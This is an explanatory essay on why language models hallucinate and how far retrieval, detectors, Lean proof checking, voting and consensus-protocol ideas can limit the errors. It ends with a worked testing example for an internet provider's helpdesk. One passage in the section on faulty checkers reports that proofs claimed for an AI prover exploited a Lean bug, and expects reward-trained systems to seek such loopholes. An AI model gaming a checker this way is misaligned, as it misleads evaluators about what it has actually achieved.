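Even with the right document in its prompt, a model can add claims that the document doesn't support. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard that the company Vectara published on 22 October 2026. On that leaderboard, the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did better than all four, at 5.6%. These rates count unsupported claims, some of which may be true, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of false answers on a factual test.

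Retrieval still prevents many errors. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims against documents. On 141 test claims, the system made five serious errors, while the same model without retrieval made 20, because its own knowledge of state traffic law was "confident and often wrong". Serious errors also rose from five to 13 when the researchers asked the model directly for a verdict instead of having it restate the claim, quote the relevant passage and compare the two. In most of the extra errors, the model called a true claim false, typically one with a negative such as "can't" or "don't need".

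Retrieval had made the system safer, but the full system also wrongly answered "not covered" for 23 claims that the documents settled. In 13 of those cases, the search had failed to find the right passage.

The reverse problem arises when the documents don't contain the answer and the model gives one anyway. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial retrieval products on such questions. The products answered between 0% and 98% of the questions they should have declined, depending on their policy. About 2% of every retrieval system's answers were wrong despite having sources attached. Typically, the search had found text that didn't settle the question, and the model had answered anyway. A company choosing such a product should include in its trial questions that its documents can't answer.

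The choice of model can matter as much as the documents. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), systems using GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 0% in several settings, while a system using the much smaller Llama3-8B reached 46.6% on one category of questions about the European Union's data protection law.

Results on synthetic tasks can also be too optimistic. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) gave models documentation to help them write code that calls web services. Averaged over a subset of the models, hallucinations fell by 82% on synthetic tasks but only 10% on real ones when the model had to write the whole call. Most models also began including unnecessary parameters, apparently because the documentation mentioned them.

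Retrieval takes extra time for each question, and somebody has to maintain the sources. It also can't help where no source exists, such as for what most people had for lunch last Tuesday. A calculator removes arithmetic mistakes, but the model still has to enter the right calculation. A tool that runs code can't solve the halting problem, because the tool is a program too.

### Training a detector

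A company could leave the model unchanged and train a second program to detect its hallucinations. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied when this can work. They adapted Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, in which an opponent secretly picks a language from a list and reveals its strings one at a time. Here the strings represent statements, and the chosen language contains all the true ones. The detector can also check whether the model can produce a given statement. After each new example, it must decide whether the model can produce anything false. It succeeds if all its decisions are right from some point on.

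Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed for a given list exactly when a program could identify the chosen language from the same examples. Gold showed that such identification is impossible even for some simple lists.

In the earlier game with integers, the opponent can defeat a detector with the same trick that defeats a program that has to name the language. Suppose the model can produce any integer. Each time the detector reports that the model hallucinates, the opponent reveals the next lower number. In the end every integer turns out to be valid, so the model never hallucinated, and the detector was wrong infinitely often.

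The general proof turns any successful detector into a program that identifies the language. The program runs the detector on each candidate on the list as if the candidate were a model's output. The detector eventually flags any candidate that contains something false. If a candidate lacks a true statement, the opponent eventually reveals that statement, and the program rejects the candidate. The program always picks the first candidate that passes both tests, and from some point on, that candidate is the right one.

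The obstacle disappears if the opponent must also reveal every false statement and label it as false. The detector then only has to check whether the model can produce any of them. In the game with integers, the detector can tell that the model hallucinates once the number 4 is labelled "false". This method works for every list of candidates.

Both results are less relevant to everyday detection than they might seem. They concern whether a model can produce any false statement, whereas users want to know whether one particular answer is false. An ordinary language model can always produce a false statement, because it gives every string some probability. In this game, a detector could answer the users' question by calling a statement false until it appears among the true examples. It would always be right eventually, but useless in practice, because it would flag every true statement it hadn't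 seen yet. The method with labels has the opposite weakness, since it catches only errors that somebody has already labelled.

A practical detector has to generalise from labelled statements to new ones. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels reliable detection would need, and whether it would still work if some labels were wrong.

Measuring a detector's success is hard as well. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had three language models judge the same answers before and after a repair. The share of answers judged hallucinatory fell by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. A team that uses one automatic judge can't tell from that judge's score alone how much the answers have improved.

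The main cost of a detector is the labelling, which requires subject experts. Where experts disagree, or where nobody will know the answer for years, there may be no reliable labels to train on. Mistakes also do more harm than in a consensus protocol, where a failure detector that wrongly reports that a working computer has failed only causes a delay. If a hallucination detector misses an error, the user gets the false answer.

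### Proofs that a computer can check

Some tasks have a checker, a procedure outside the model that accepts or rejects its output. One example is Lean, a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, called the kernel, checks every step of a proof. If the kernel is sound, it will reject every wrong proof, however many the model proposes.

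A system that releases only proofs the kernel accepts has a safety guarantee, because it never releases an invalid proof of the formal statement. It doesn't guarantee liveness, since the model may never find a proof. The diagonal theorems don't contradict this, because in them the truth can be any computable function, whereas the rules of logic settle whether a proof is valid before the model produces it.

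In 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They object to using it as a check on the written proof, because the two use different arguments in places. For example, one estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in Lean requires five and is therefore weaker. A mathematician who wants to reuse that estimate can't rely on Lean for it, though Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

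They show how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, which states that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At *x* = 0, the original expression is 1, but the false factorisation gives −1. The chatbot found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Anyone who thought Lean had approved the original argument would have been misled. When a model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, nothing checks the result against the written proof.

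### Whether the formal statement means what people intended

A more serious problem arises when the translation changes the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues consider the smallest *n* for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards. There is no such *n*, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of these numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore treats the nonexistent *n* as 0 and accepts a theorem about it.

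*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such defects in five sets of Lean problems used to test AI systems. Programs searched about 10,000 problems, including several versions of the same sets, and raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases a program proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a proof from them means nothing. Some of the mistakes came from Lean's conventions. In its arithmetic for whole numbers from 0 upwards, for example, 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0.

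Error rates for translation vary widely. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), AI agents translated 20 papers into Lean, and four experts in mathematical optimization compared 494 of the resulting statements with the originals and judged 473 (95.7%) faithful. The other 21 came from seven of the papers, and Lean had accepted the proofs in all seven. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes unfaithful translations in which some formal theorems assumed what the original theorem was supposed to derive, and some definitions were too narrow to cover every intended case.

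A project by Meta fared much worse. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 verified pieces of Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta had reported translating 56% of the target statements in one book, but a reviewer, Jack McCarthy, couldn't find one of these translations without a fatal error.

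Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program, even one that could solve the halting problem, can determine for every mathematical text whether a faithful translation exists. This impossibility theorem is another worst-case result. The proof uses definitions that make sense only if certain equations have no solutions, and no program can always determine whether solutions exist. The proof gives no reason to expect such definitions in an ordinary paper, so the 95.7% from *Paper2Lean* is a better guide to what to expect from one.

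Lean can't certify that a translation is faithful, even when it is. As *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) puts it, "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence", so someone has to read both and compare them. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a procedure in which AI agents that didn't write the translation review it. They check separately whether the formal statement implies the original claim and whether the original claim implies the formal statement, but they can still share a mistake.

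Theorists of language generation have begun to use similar methods. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) has Lean proofs for all 64 of its numbered statements, and separate AI audits compared the formal versions with the paper's definitions, assumptions and quantifiers.

The checker can be faulty too. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one command could report success for a proof that had not passed the kernel's normal checks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. They expect systems trained with rewards to find and exploit any such loophole, and recommend that evaluators use corrected versions of Lean and restrict which commands a proof may contain.

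Formal proofs also take more work than written ones. In the tensor network project, a ten-line sketch of one theorem became a 70-line Lean file. Software developers more often use test suites, which take less work but check only some of a program's behaviour. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that an AI agent that misunderstands a request may write a program and tests that share the misunderstanding, so the program passes every test but does the wrong thing. A second agent can write the tests instead, but this helps less if it reads the first agent's code or explanations.

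Many questions have no checker at all. No proof checker can verify a stranger's birthday or decide whether a summary is fair.

### Taking a vote

A system can also run a model several times on the same question and take the majority answer. This can reduce the error rate, but it doesn't exempt the system from the diagonal theorems, because Xu and colleagues count a group of models as a single model.

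Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

Now suppose that half the errors are shared. On 5% of questions, all the models are wrong together. On the rest, each is wrong independently about 5.3% of the time, so each still has an overall error rate of 10%. The majority is wrong on all of the 5%, and on about 0.8% of the other questions, which makes about 5.8% in total. Adding more models helps very little:

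| Number of votes | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority if half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to compare ways of combining nine votes. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the error rate approaches the probability that a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. It also calculates that if the correlation between votes is 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters varies about as much as that of ten independent voters. Ben-Or's consensus protocol didn't have this problem because its computers tossed separate coins.

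A simple majority may not be the best rule for a committee when wrong acceptances and wrong rejections do different amounts of harm. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to votes from 28 language models on four tasks. Practitioners can use the fitted model to choose how many votes a committee should require to accept something, given how harmful each kind of error is.

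### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how well voting can work under favourable conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake per thousand moves would have practically no chance of finishing without an error.

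They asked for each move separately and gave the model only a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability *p*, there is only one wrong alternative and the required lead is *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

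With one error per thousand answers and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the task has about a 99.9% chance of success. With a lead of two, the chance is about 35%.

The system completed the task without an error using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model released in 2025. The system needed at least three answers per move, or more than three million in total. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per move.

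Even here, the errors weren't fully independent. If they had been, the first two answers would both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often when Meyerson and colleagues accepted very long or badly formatted answers. They therefore discarded such answers, which were also more likely to be wrong individually. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

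The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt contained a working strategy, each move had one correct answer, and the system could compare answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a long task reliably. Their method requires each step to be small enough that the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. They leave open which important problems people can divide into such steps.

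### When models make the same mistakes

Voting corrects occasional slips, but not a mistake that a model makes every time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with reworded versions of the same questions. Each model was consistently wrong on about 5% of the questions, and in 77.7% of those cases it gave the same wrong answer to all three variants. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each multiple-choice question in eight ways. The twelve models it tested gave the same wrong answer all eight times on between 12.1% and 27.0% of questions. The consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment would miss errors like these, because it abstains only when two answers differ.

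Using different models helps less than one might hope because they often make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or underlying design, and between models that are individually accurate. An engineer who picks the most accurate models for a committee may therefore choose ones that tend to make the same mistakes.

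In a test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

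Those 15 answers would have been much more useful with a sound checker, because only one of them would have had to be right. If a model finds a valid proof in 10% of independent attempts, 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one, and Lean will reject the invalid ones. A majority vote among the same attempts would usually fail.

Models can also make the same mistakes because they read the same source. *FinVeriQA* (2026) replaced figures in financial documents with plausible wrong ones. When all the evidence was corrupted, accuracy fell to zero, but the model's repeated answers agreed with one another as often as before. A check against the same documents left 65% of the answers wrong and unflagged, because the passage it consulted contained the wrong figure. A check against evidence from an independent source left 23% wrong and unflagged.

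Models don't always make the same errors. In one experiment in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), voting corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which a single model had failed. But one model's failures were concentrated on one of the seven substances tested, and another's on three others. There was a 4/7 probability of no overlap by chance alone, and the paper calls the result weak evidence about correlation.

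Voting multiplies the cost of an answer by the number of attempts, and it works only if a program can check whether two answers agree, which is easy for a date or a chess move but hard for an essay. Before paying for more votes, an engineer can test the system on questions with known answers and count how often every attempt gives the same wrong answer. More votes from the same models will correct few of those errors, so the money may be better spent on a checker or a better source.

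## Where the comparison with distributed computing fails

Consensus protocols such as Paxos guarantee agreement in every run but don't guarantee that a decision will be reached. A language model that made the same tradeoff would never state a falsehood but would sometimes give no answer. This is possible only if there is a way to tell, before the model answers, whether its answer is right.

Paxos determines whether it is safe to decide on a value by counting the servers that have accepted a proposal. A language model has no comparable count. Its confidence is only an estimate and can be high for a wrong answer, so a confidence threshold lowers the error rate but doesn't guarantee correct answers. The exceptions are systems that can check an answer with an exact test, such as a database lookup or a proof checker.

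### Late messages and false sentences

A crash or a delay is at least visible, because an expected message doesn't arrive on time. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), work out how long a computer must wait before it can treat a message as missing. Suppose producing and delivering a message takes at most 10 milliseconds, and two computers' clocks never differ by more than 2 milliseconds. A message due to leave at noon by the sender's clock then arrives no later than 12 milliseconds after noon by the receiver's. If the message arrives later, the sender must be faulty, and the receiver can safely ignore the message.

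When a language model invents a date of birth, the answer arrives on time and in the right format, so a timeout can't detect the error. A hallucination is therefore closer to a Byzantine fault, in which a computer sends wrong information, than to a crash. Lamport and his co-authors note that designers often save money by assuming that a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly". Paxos and Raft both rely on that assumption, which a language model violates whenever it hallucinates, so they are weaker precedents for language models than protocols that tolerate Byzantine faults.

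### Agreement and truth

Even a protocol that tolerates Byzantine faults doesn't establish what is true. In the story that gave these faults their name, generals camped around a city must adopt a common plan, although some of them are traitors. Lamport and colleagues require that all the loyal generals adopt the same plan and that a few traitors can't make them adopt a bad one. They define the first requirement precisely but don't try to define a bad plan. Instead, they have the generals vote. A few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals split almost evenly, and Lamport and colleagues argue that neither plan could then be called bad.

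That reasoning works when the generals' opinions are the only standard for judging a plan, but not when the question is factual. If three models put someone's birthday in May and three put it in June, the even split doesn't make both months acceptable.

In a real system, the general who gives the order might be a radar, and the others might be the computers that process its signal. If the radar reports an aircraft that isn't there, a correct protocol ensures that every working computer uses the same false report. Lamport and colleagues recommend installing several radars when the input is important. Consensus protocols don't ensure that the input is accurate, but accuracy is the main problem for the designer of a language model.

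### Proofs of exactly what is enough

Researchers on consensus worked out the least information about crashes that a protocol needs. Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg studied a failure detector that gives each computer the name of a leader. It can name crashed computers, or give different computers different leaders, for any finite time, but from some point on it must give all the working computers the same working leader. They proved that this is enough for consensus and that no weaker detector is, because any failure detector that makes consensus possible also provides enough information to build this one.

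*Simple CHT* (Gafni and Kuznetsov, 2013) gives a shorter proof for computers that communicate through shared memory. The proof starts with a failure detector that makes consensus possible. The computers keep a shared record of its reports, and each uses the record to simulate many runs of the consensus protocol in which at most one computer stalls. Because these simulations use old reports instead of live ones, the impossibility theorem applies to them, and at least one simulated run never reaches a decision. That run would have reached a decision if every working computer had kept taking steps, so exactly one working computer must have stalled in it. All the computers eventually settle on the same undecided run and name the computer that stalled in it as leader.

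Dwork and colleagues are similarly exact about numbers. They list the smallest number of computers that can reach consensus for four kinds of fault under several timing assumptions. Only one entry is uncertain, and it must be one of two consecutive numbers.

Consensus papers also use different definitions, but a protocol that meets a stricter definition also meets the more lenient ones. The strict version of validity requires that if all the computers start with the same value, they decide on it. The lenient version requires this only when no computer is faulty. Most of the protocols that Dwork and colleagues describe meet the strict version, and the paper's impossibility proofs apply even to the lenient one.

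Definitions of hallucination are less neatly related than the definitions used in distributed computing. A statement can fail a check against a source document but pass a check against the facts, or the reverse, so a result about one kind of hallucination may not apply to the other.

Hallucination research has some exact results too. Karbasi and colleagues proved when a detector can succeed in their game, and conformal methods have a proven limit on the average error. But the evidence for retrieval, consistency checks and calibration training comes mostly from measurements on particular models and questions. There is a proof that Paxos running on five servers survives two crashes, but an engineer who adds retrieval to a chatbot has to measure the error rate, and measure it again after changing the model or the documents.

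### Limits that still stand

The 1985 theorem is an encouraging precedent partly because engineers found low-overhead ways around it. Some other limits have been harder to get around. For example, if up to *m* computers may behave arbitrarily and messages carry no signatures, agreement takes at least 3*m* + 1 computers, so tolerating one faulty computer takes at least four and tolerating two takes at least seven.

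Three generals can't guarantee agreement among the loyal ones if one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose a commander sends an order to Lieutenants A and B, who then compare what they received. A has received "attack", but B reports "retreat". If B is lying, A must obey the loyal commander and attack. If the commander is the traitor, B may be telling the truth. A can't distinguish these cases, so A has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, B has to retreat after receiving "retreat". A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

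The result for larger groups follows from this one. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing two of the six.

Settling for approximate agreement doesn't help either. Suppose three generals had a method that brought their attack times within ten minutes of each other despite one traitor. The commander could then order a 1:00 attack to mean "attack" and a 2:00 attack to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose time fell well between the two would ask what the other lieutenant had decided and do the same, or retreat if the other hadn't decided either. The generals would then have exact agreement, which is impossible.

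If nobody can forge a signed order, the generals can cope with any number of traitors. The lieutenants can show each other the orders they received, and two conflicting orders with the commander's signature expose him. The guarantee is no longer absolute, because a signature is just data and a faulty computer might produce the right data by chance, but designers can make that as improbable as they like.

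The signed protocol also needs dependable time limits. Dwork and colleagues proved that under partial synchrony, where the limit on delays is unknown or holds only eventually, signatures don't lower the minimum number of computers below 3*m* + 1. Similarly, Aspnes notes that consensus in an asynchronous network still needs a majority of the computers to be working, even with a failure detector that eventually stops making mistakes.

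Engineers deal with the limits on distributed computing by paying for more computers. Likewise, somebody has to provide the missing facts behind the singleton bound, because no training method can supply them.

The 3*m* + 1 rule does not suit a committee of language models. The generals need it because a traitor can tell different people different things. If one reliable program collects a single answer from each model, three right answers outvote two wrong ones, so five models can tolerate two errors. Both the 3*m* + 1 rule and majority voting assume a maximum number of faults, and a mistake that most of the models share exceeds it.

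### Are the classic theorems a category mistake?

In *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong*, Borrill (2026) argues that computer scientists have mistaken a design choice, the one-way message, for a law of nature. He calls this a category mistake, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A one-way message may or may not reach the receiver. Borrill would replace it with a two-sided exchange that either completes at both ends or changes nothing at either. He accepts that the impossibility theorems are valid for systems that use one-way messages.

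Borrill's targets include the Two Generals problem. Two generals must attack together or not at all, and the enemy may capture their messengers. Each confirmation needs its own confirmation, so the generals can never both be sure of the plan. Borrill argues that a completed two-sided exchange would make both of them sure at once.

A defender of the theorems would object that no one could build such an exchange on a link that sometimes loses signals. Suppose both ends complete the exchange in one run, and consider the same run with the last signal lost. The end that sent it can't tell the difference, so it still completes the exchange, and the other end must do the same or the two would disagree. The last signal was therefore unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes each earlier signal in turn, until both ends complete the exchange although nothing has arrived. This is impossible, because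 one end would hold a message it never received. Limiting delays doesn't help, since the argument doesn't depend on how long signals take.

Borrill has since clarified his assumptions in *Circumventing the CAP Theorem with Open Æthernet* (2026), a companion paper that he revised in October. It lists four, one of which is that both ends of a link reach the same outcome even if the link loses data or fails in one direction only. The paper doesn't prove that his design achieves this. Borrill also acknowledges that, from one end, a broken link looks the same as a crashed computer.

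He also writes that the proof of the 1985 theorem requires the ability to "lose" a message in transit, but Fischer and colleagues assume that the network delivers every message. Gafni and Losa explain that consensus is impossible even without messages, when the computers communicate by reading and writing shared memory and one of them may crash.

Borrill replies in effect that reads and writes are one-sided too. He cites Maurice Herlihy's result that computers can reach consensus if they can swap the contents of two memory locations in a single step. But the shared memory in that result keeps working when a computer crashes. In Borrill's design, the two locations are in the network cards of two separate machines, so if one machine loses power, its memory location is lost too.

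Borrill (2026) states in *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* that his system avoids the 1985 theorem by working outside the theorem's model, since every exchange has a known time limit. A defender could agree and add that the idea isn't new. In the original paper, Fischer and colleagues called for more realistic timing assumptions, and Harvard's lecture notes advise students that "we need to change the model!"

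On the CAP theorem, Borrill argues that a write between two separated servers doesn't happen, so their copies stay the same and each can carry on with local work. But a customer in London who tries to change her address during the separation can't, and the theorem counts that as a loss of availability. Borrill has given up availability to keep consistency, as Google did with Spanner.

The companion paper on CAP makes a more modest and more convincing case. It proposes a mesh in which most machines connect to eight neighbours and can route around many broken links within microseconds, before other software notices. If each link has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, Borrill calculates that a chain of ten machines has about a nine-in-a-million chance of splitting, compared with about four in a trillion for a three-by-three grid. The failure rate is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes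 that links fail independently, which they wouldn't if they shared a power supply. The mesh would make partitions rarer, but Borrill accepts that a cut cable can still divide a network.

### The case for the comparison

Borrill and a defender of the theorems could agree that an impossibility proof helps people find out what to change. When Fischer and colleagues published their 1985 paper, they could already cite eight works that had changed the timing assumptions or relaxed the requirements.

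Readers can use the hallucination proofs in the same way, by finding the step where each assumption matters. The diagonal proof works only if the model gives an answer that can be contradicted, and the statistical bound applies only if the model produces new claims about as often as its source does. In both cases, the requirement to answer is an assumption to relax.

The two fields also share a method for showing what a workaround requires. Gafni and Kuznetsov build the leader component from any failure detector that can solve consensus, and Karbasi and colleagues use the same kind of argument for hallucination detectors. Suppose a company claimed that its detector, trained only on true statements, would eventually always be right about whether a model can produce falsehoods. The company would also be claiming to solve Gold's problem of identifying a language from examples, which has no general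 solution.

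## A worked review of one system

To find out what a hallucination theorem means for a particular system, a practitioner can work through six steps:

1. Write out the guarantee that the theorem rules out and the assumptions its proof uses, including its definition of hallucination.
2. Check which of those assumptions hold for the system.
3. Calculate the error rate the theorem predicts, if it predicts one.
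4. Choose an assumption or a guarantee to relax.
5. Work out what the relaxation costs.
6. Test how many errors remain when people use the system as they normally would.

Consider an invented example. An internet provider wants a language model to answer the 10,000 questions its customers send each day. The provider has trained the model on 200,000 old helpdesk answers, and the model replies to everything from memory. In a trial, staff marked its answers and sorted the questions into three groups:

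- 7,000 routine questions a day, such as how to restart a router. The model gets 98% of these right.
- 2,000 troubleshooting questions, such as why a connection slows down in the evening. It gets 80% right.
- 1,000 unusual questions, such as a disputed charge after a house move. It gets 40% right.

### What the theorems rule out here

One manager has read that hallucination is inevitable and wonders whether the project is hopeless. The theorem that Xu and colleagues proved for all computable models rules out a very strong guarantee: that a model will eventually be right about every possible string of text, whatever the truth turns out to be. Four of its assumptions matter here:

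- The model learns about the truth only from examples. This holds as long as the assistant replies from memory.
- The model answers some questions from outside its training data. This also holds, because customers keep asking new things.
- Each question has exactly one correct answer. This fails, since there are many good ways to explain how to restart a router. It doesn't help the provider much, though, because the proof also works with a set of acceptable answers.
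- The truth could be any computable function. This fails too. The provider's prices and procedures determine the right answers, and nobody chooses them to contradict the model.

The theorem therefore gives the provider no reason to expect a wrong answer about routers. The provider still can't promise a correct answer to every question, because a customer could paste in a program and ask whether it will ever stop.

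The singleton bound predicts an error rate only for facts that follow no pattern, such as the date when a customer's contract ends. Suppose 10% of the 200,000 training answers concern a fact that appears nowhere else. The formula published by Kalai and colleagues deducts about 24 percentage points for a sample of that size, so the bound is negative and the provider learns nothing from it. Even a singleton rate of 30% would give a bound of less than 6%, and only if the model still imitated its training text closely. The trial is much more informative because it shows that the assistant would make 1,140 errors a day, an error rate of 11.4%.

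### Choosing a relaxation and pricing it

Suppose a correct answer earns one point for the staff time it saves, and an error loses nine points for repeat calls, refunds and lost customers. A question that the assistant passes to staff scores zero, since staff would have answered it anyway. Errors can be expensive because a company may have to honour what its chatbot tells people. Xu and colleagues cite Air Canada, which was liable after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight.

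| Group | Right | Wrong | Daily score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 6,860 | 140 | 5,600 |
| Troubleshooting | 1,600 | 400 | −2,000 |
| Unusual | 400 | 600 | −5,000 |
| All questions | 8,860 | 1,140 | −1,400 |

If the assistant answers every question, it is right almost 89% of the time but still does more harm than good. The easiest assumption to relax is that it must answer every question. With a penalty of nine for each error, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 90%, so the assistant should answer only the routine questions. It then makes 140 errors a day and scores 5,600.

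In exchange, the provider gives up 2,000 correct answers a day, and its staff must handle 3,000 questions, which takes 50 employees if each can handle 60 a day. Customers may also dislike waiting. If the delay subtracts one point per question, the provider does equally well whether the assistant answers the troubleshooting questions or passes them on. The unusual questions are worth passing on unless the delay subtracts more than five points.

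The provider could instead try to make more questions safe to answer. If letting the system look up answers in the provider's manuals raised its accuracy on troubleshooting questions from 80% to 95%, those questions would add 1,000 points a day instead of losing 2,000, not counting the cost of keeping the manuals up to date.

A program that flags doubtful answers might help with the routine group. Suppose it catches 90% of the wrong answers but also flags 5% of the right ones, and staff take over every flagged question. It would stop 126 errors and hold back 343 correct answers, raising the score from 5,600 to 6,391. Most of the flagged answers would be right because right answers are much more common.

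Some of the unusual questions, such as "Which plan is best for me?", don't have a single right answer. For these, the assistant could follow Venugopal's advice and ask for the missing information, such as how many people share the connection. It might not need to involve staff.

All of this depends on the assistant recognising which group a question belongs to. If a tenth of the unusual questions pass as routine, the assistant answers another 100 questions, gets 60 of them wrong and loses 500 points. Telling the model about the penalty probably isn't enough to prevent this, since the models Kalai and colleagues tested were overconfident even when told the scoring rule. The provider should measure the assistant's accuracy on each kind of question and use the results to decide which kinds it may answer.

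The plan is also sensitive to the 98% figure. If the assistant is really right about only 93% of routine questions, it makes 490 errors a day and the score falls to 2,100. At 90% the score is zero, and below that it is negative.

### Testing what remains

The provider needs enough test questions to tell 98% accuracy from 90%. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, suggests at least 30 to 50 test questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find obvious faults, but not for this decision. If the assistant gets one of 50 questions wrong, its measured accuracy is 98%, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 89%, where the assistant would lose points. With two errors in 100 questions, the lower end is 93%. With 20 errors in 1,000, it is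 about 97%, which would still give a score of 4,900.

IMDA recommends setting the pass mark before the test, so that nobody moves it after seeing the results. The provider might decide in advance to launch only if the whole confidence interval is above 95%.

Rare errors take far more testing to detect. Suppose a vendor offers an improved assistant that answered 3,000 randomly chosen routine questions without an error. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of getting all 3,000 right would be 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.1%. At 7,000 questions a day, that could still mean up to about seven errors daily.

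As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate is three divided by the number of error-free tests. To show that an assistant makes fewer than one error per million answers, the provider would need about three million error-free answers, more than a year's worth of routine questions.

People get these numbers wrong easily. A footnote in IMDA's guidance says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. It actually takes about 92,000. With 10,000, the chance of seeing even one failure is only 63%.

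The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what customers ask and that the marking catches every wrong answer. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 questions reworded a hundred times each, they aren't a random sample of 3,000 customer questions. If the marking program misses half of the wrong answers, a test that finds no errors supports a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

The result no longer applies once people use the assistant differently. Suppose the provider launches a new tariff, and a tenth of routine questions are now about it. If the assistant gets 48% of those right, its accuracy on routine questions falls from 98% to 93%, even though nobody has changed the software. IMDA describes tests before launch as a "snapshot" and recommends testing again at regular intervals, in response to user feedback, and after any significant change to the model, its instructions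 or the systems connected to it.

The provider also needs to test the whole assistant, not just the language model inside it. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms, and points out that connecting a model to a company's existing data and processes adds places where something can fail. A correct answer can hide such a fault. If the assistant retrieves last year's price list but happens to give the current price anyway, it passes the test, and the fault shows only when the price changes.

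### What the misreadings look like

A vendor might tell the provider, "Our assistant looks up every answer, so the impossibility theorems don't apply and it doesn't hallucinate." The theorem by Xu and colleagues may not apply to the assistant, but that doesn't mean the assistant avoids mistakes, or even that it makes few of them. The provider should ask for the error rate on its own customers' questions, the number of questions in the test, and how many of them the assistant declined to answer.

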